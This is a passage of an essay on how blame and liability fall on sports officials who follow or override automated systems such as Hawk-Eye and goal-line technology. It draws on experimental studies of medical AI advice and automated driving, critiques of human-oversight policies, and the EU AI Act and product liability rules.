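Bernstein's jurors were harder on a radiologist who contradicted an AI system that was right than on one who agreed with a system that was wrong. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, compared the same two mistakes in decisions about treatment. They asked a representative sample of 2,000 American adults about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient always came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made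 that decision.

Lawyers had worried that doctors would avoid unusual AI advice because courts favour standard care. In the experiment, rejecting such advice gave the doctor no protection. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the test in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely on medical experts instead of juries. A higher rating means that the doctor seemed more reasonable:

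| Doctor's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

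All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice, going against both the machine and normal practice. An official who overrides a well-established system is in a similar position, because following the system has become normal practice.

The penalty seems to be shrinking. Among Americans, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. The two surveys used different recruitment panels and excluded different shares of their participants, so some of the fall may not be real. But Bernstein said in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the way people see AI and its effect on human liability is changing quickly. Sports bodies should be wary of basing rules on a survey several years old.

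### Drivers and automated cars

At Villa Park and on Centre Court, a system missed something and an official then failed to correct it. Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) studied how people divide the blame in cases like this. They described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a main driver and a standby driver shared control. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

In some crashes, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver wrongly intervened. People blamed the driver who made the mistake, and it made little difference whether that driver was human or machine. In other crashes, the main driver made an error and the standby driver didn't intervene. Both were at fault, but people rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on 100-point scales of blame and causal responsibility. This held in the first two studies, with 786 and 382 participants.

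People also blamed the machine less when a human was present. They gave it 68 points when machines were both main driver and standby, but 57 when it was the main driver and a human was on standby, although it had behaved identically. Elish calls this pattern a moral crumple zone.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Across five studies, the gap between human and machine ranged from 2.6 to 17.5 points, and it was smallest in the largest study, which had 2,000 participants. Blaming one party also need not reduce the blame on another. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) points out that someone may blame an AI system to show commitment to a norm and also blame its developers to condemn what they did. It also found that considerations such as fairness affected how much people blamed the humans involved but not how much they blamed the AI.

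### What carries over to sport

The experiments most relevant to umpires are about trust. *Who made the decisions* (Jang, Kang and Kang, 2021) found that people thought human umpires' ball and strike calls were fairer and more credible than a robot's, though the difference shrank when the robot had human-like features. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) found nearly the opposite outside sport. In six experiments with 2,794 participants, people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer if it came from AI than from a person, because they saw the AI as unemotional. Reminding them that AI can be biased weakened this preference.

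Both findings may be right. Choi and Chao asked about decisions that went against the participants themselves, so their results may apply more to a batter than to a neutral spectator. Attitudes may also have changed since 2021, and Korean fans have now watched three seasons of automated calls.

Neither experiment measured whom people blame when an official and a system disagree. *From bad calls to system errors* (2026), an opinion article on officiating, recommends studying how athletes, referees and spectators understand responsibility for these disagreements. Researchers could adapt the design of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), in which people imagine assessing loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. After a bad outcome, they rate their own responsibility from 0 to 100. Referees could similarly rate their responsibility for a missed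 goal when working with either a human assistant or a goal-line system.

Until someone does this, the medical results are the best guide, and their general pattern probably applies to officiating too. A clear machine verdict makes a human error look worse because everyone can see that the right answer was available.

The amounts almost certainly don't carry over to sport. Football's Laws free referees from legal liability, so they risk abuse, lost appointments and perhaps lost bonuses rather than damages. Mock jurors also have no team, whereas a supporter may forgive an official who overrides the system in their team's favour but never one who overrides it against them. The medical cases all have one victim, the patient, while a wrong call in sport nearly always helps one side as much as it harms the other. An official who wrongly disallows a goal therefore can't claim to have erred on the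 side of caution, as a radiologist can after ordering an unnecessary scan.

### Why a careful official defers

If officials expect more trouble for overriding a system that proves right than for following one that proves wrong, they have a reason to follow it even when they think it is mistaken. Let p be the probability that the system is right, given everything the official has seen. Let V be the penalty for overriding a correct system and F the penalty for following a wrong one. Overriding has an expected penalty of pV and following has one of (1 − p)F, so an official who wants to avoid trouble overrides only if

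p < F / (F + V).

When the penalties are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the official does whatever is more likely to be correct. If V is 10 points and F is 2, the threshold falls to 2/12, or about 17%, so the official needs to be more than 83% sure that the system is wrong.

Suppose an assistant referee hears an offside alert for an attacker he thought was onside. After weighing the alert against what he saw, he thinks there is a 30% chance that it is right. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 10 = 3 points for keeping the flag down and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points for raising it, so he raises it, although he thinks this is probably the wrong call. If his estimate is accurate, he will make 30 correct decisions in 100 such situations, instead of the 70 he would make by keeping the flag down.

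A league can create this incentive unintentionally. Suppose both mistakes carry the same 10-point penalty. Every wrong override is noticed because viewers see the animation, but reviewers notice only one in five cases of wrongly following the system. The expected value of F is then 2, and the assistant behaves as before. If the league checked a random sample of calls on which official and system agreed, and caught half of these mistakes, F would rise to 5. His expected penalty would then be 3.5 points for raising the flag and 3 for keeping it down, so he would trust his own judgement.

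The league could also reward officials who correctly override the system. In the first example, the reward would have to be 8 points to bring the threshold back to 50%. Lowering the penalty for an honest wrong override would be simpler.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some pressure on officials to defer to the technology, because they may be overconfident. The calculation assumes that the assistant's estimate of 30% is accurate. If alerts he considers 30% likely to be right are actually right 60% of the time, he makes more correct decisions by following them. A league can check for overconfidence by comparing officials' recorded first calls with a later review. If it finds that officials are overconfident, it should show them the results rather than rely on fear, because fear also discourages them from overriding the system in the rare cases when it has plainly failed.

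Real officials don't calculate like this, but they seem to respond to consequences. Almog and colleagues found that once players could challenge calls, tennis officials made fewer of the mistakes that were awkward to correct, though the data could not show why. Other professionals also expect to be held responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents thought the radiologist would take legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, and another 41% wanted radiologists and manufacturers to share it.

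### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these often make matters worse. He examined 41 policies that required some form of human oversight. Some banned decisions made solely by a machine, some required that a person be able to override it, and others required the person's involvement to be "meaningful".

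His first objection is that the policies assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, when experiments show that people are bad at this. They follow wrong advice and override good advice, and explanations of the algorithm's output do not reliably help.

His second objection follows from the first, because requiring oversight that doesn't work gives false reassurance. The requirement makes a flawed system look legitimate, so an agency can adopt it on the grounds that a person will check it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who has little power over the system.

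Green would put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that justification and reject it.

Football's rules fit parts of Green's description. The referee has the final say over an offside decision but cannot check the measurement, and saying that "the referee's decision is final" can sound like an explanation when the real questions are about FIFA's settings. The rules fit less well in other respects, because Green was writing about decisions such as whether to jail a defendant before trial, where nobody may ever learn what would have happened otherwise. Officials can usually find out within minutes whether a ball was in, so a league can easily test its oversight and has little excuse for not doing so.

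A more direct reply is that removing the umpire can be worse. An umpire who rarely improves a working system may still be the only protection when it stops, as Nico Helwerth was when he called two balls out at Wimbledon without knowing that the tracking was off. Green's argument requires Wimbledon to show that an umpire in his position can do what the rules expect, not to remove him. Wimbledon would have to test this by switching off the tracking in practice matches and counting the missed calls.

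Green's remedy, institutional oversight, has a weakness in sport. A governing body often chooses the system, writes the rules, employs the officials and publishes the results. If it also judges whether the oversight is good enough, it will be assessing itself. To provide an outside check, players' unions and independent engineers would need access to the tests.

### Giving the human a defined role

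The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price II are less pessimistic. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they argue that lawmakers tend to add a person to an automated process without deciding what the person is for. They call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers who rely on such lists expect a human and a machine together to have the strengths of both, but the combination may have the weaknesses of both or entirely new ones.

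They identify nine roles that a human might have. A person might correct errors, keep the process going when the machine fails, justify decisions, protect the dignity of those affected or take responsibility. The person might also stand in for human values, slow the process down, help others to deal with the machine or simply preserve a job. Each role requires different abilities and support, and a person who suits one may be useless in another. Five of them apply readily to sport:

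| Role | What the official needs | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Independent evidence, and time to look at it | The VAR at Villa Park had replays but did not check them |
| Taking over after a failure | An immediate warning, and regular practice | Nobody told Helwerth that the tracking was off |
| Justifying the ruling | Knowledge of the settings and the likely error | Korean umpires could not explain a strike to Choi Ji-man |
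| Passing on the result | A clear signal, and a way to confirm it | Moon Seung-hoon announced a strike as a ball |
| Taking responsibility | Real control over the outcome | Marciniak could not check the offside measurement himself |

The last role, being the person held responsible, is the most dangerous to assign carelessly. Crootof, Kaminski and Price accept that having such a person can be valuable, but warn that the person may only absorb liability for others. A league that wants someone to answer for its tracking system should choose the executive who approved it.

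Their approach also exposes conflicts between roles. If a referee must both keep the game moving and correct the machine, one duty will suffer. The designers can then decide which matters more, instead of leaving the referee to discover the conflict during a match. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports this emphasis on design because it traces automation bias to technical choices and organisations as well as individual users.

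Green could reply that a job description doesn't give anyone the ability to do the job. Telling Skitka's students to verify every instruction gave them a clear role but did not reduce their errors. This is a good objection to only defining the role, but the two positions are compatible, because a league has to define the official's job before it can test whether the official can do it.

### The EU AI Act

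The European Union has written some of these ideas into law. Its AI Act of 2024 regulates "high-risk" systems most heavily, and three of its articles concern oversight and records.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can trace how they operated and identify risks. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and normally to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

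These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July. The high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices.

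Most officiating systems will probably not fall under these duties even then. A tracker that uses machine learning to find a ball probably counts as AI under the Act's broad definition, but the list of high-risk uses covers areas such as education, employment, essential services, border control and the courts, and does not mention sports rulings. A line-calling camera is not normally a safety component of a regulated product either. Baseball in the United States and Korea, and tennis at Wimbledon, are also outside the EU.

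Employment is the most likely exception. The list includes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, or to make decisions about promoting or dismissing them. If a European league bought a tracking system partly to evaluate its referees and decide which ones to keep, that use could be high-risk even though using the same cameras to call offside would not be. The league would then owe the referees protections that it did not owe the players affected by the offside calls. No court has ruled on this, and much would depend on the system's stated purpose and on whether the referees counted as workers.

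A league could follow the three articles voluntarily, as the Act encourages, but they would not solve every problem. Article 14's stop button resembles the switch that caused the trouble at Wimbledon, so a league would still have to make sure that using it warned the umpire. Article 12 does not expressly require a log of the official's own first call or reasons, so a log could comply without showing whether the official had disagreed. Six months is also a short time to keep logs in sport, since Jordan Chiles's case was still open more than two years after her routine.

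Green's criticism also applies to the Act. The Act requires providers to make effective oversight possible and users to choose competent overseers, but it doesn't clearly require anyone to show by experiment that those overseers catch the system's mistakes.

### Why a lost match is hard to claim for

The EU also updated its rules on defective products in 2024. The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and it covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely.

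That would have removed several of Bournemouth's difficulties with Hawk-Eye if the club could have used such a law. The match took place in England and six years too early, but the club would have had no claim anyway, because the directive compensates only natural persons. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. A player can claim, but a lost match, prize or bonus is a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover on its own. A goalkeeper whose hands were burned by a faulty battery in a sensor ball could claim for the injury, but not for a defeat caused by the same ball failing to register his team's winning goal.

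The limit is deliberate, because one wrong call can affect clubs, players, sponsors, broadcasters and gamblers. If a manufacturer had to compensate all of them even when it was not at fault, it might not be able to get insurance or sell the system at a reasonable price.

National contract and negligence laws still apply, but the claimant has to show a broken promise or carelessness, and also that the result would otherwise have been different. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault and causation easier to prove in claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A league that wants clubs to have a remedy will therefore have to write one into its own contracts. It could require the supplier to pay a fixed sum for a specified failure, such as an untracked game, so that nobody would have to prove who would have won.
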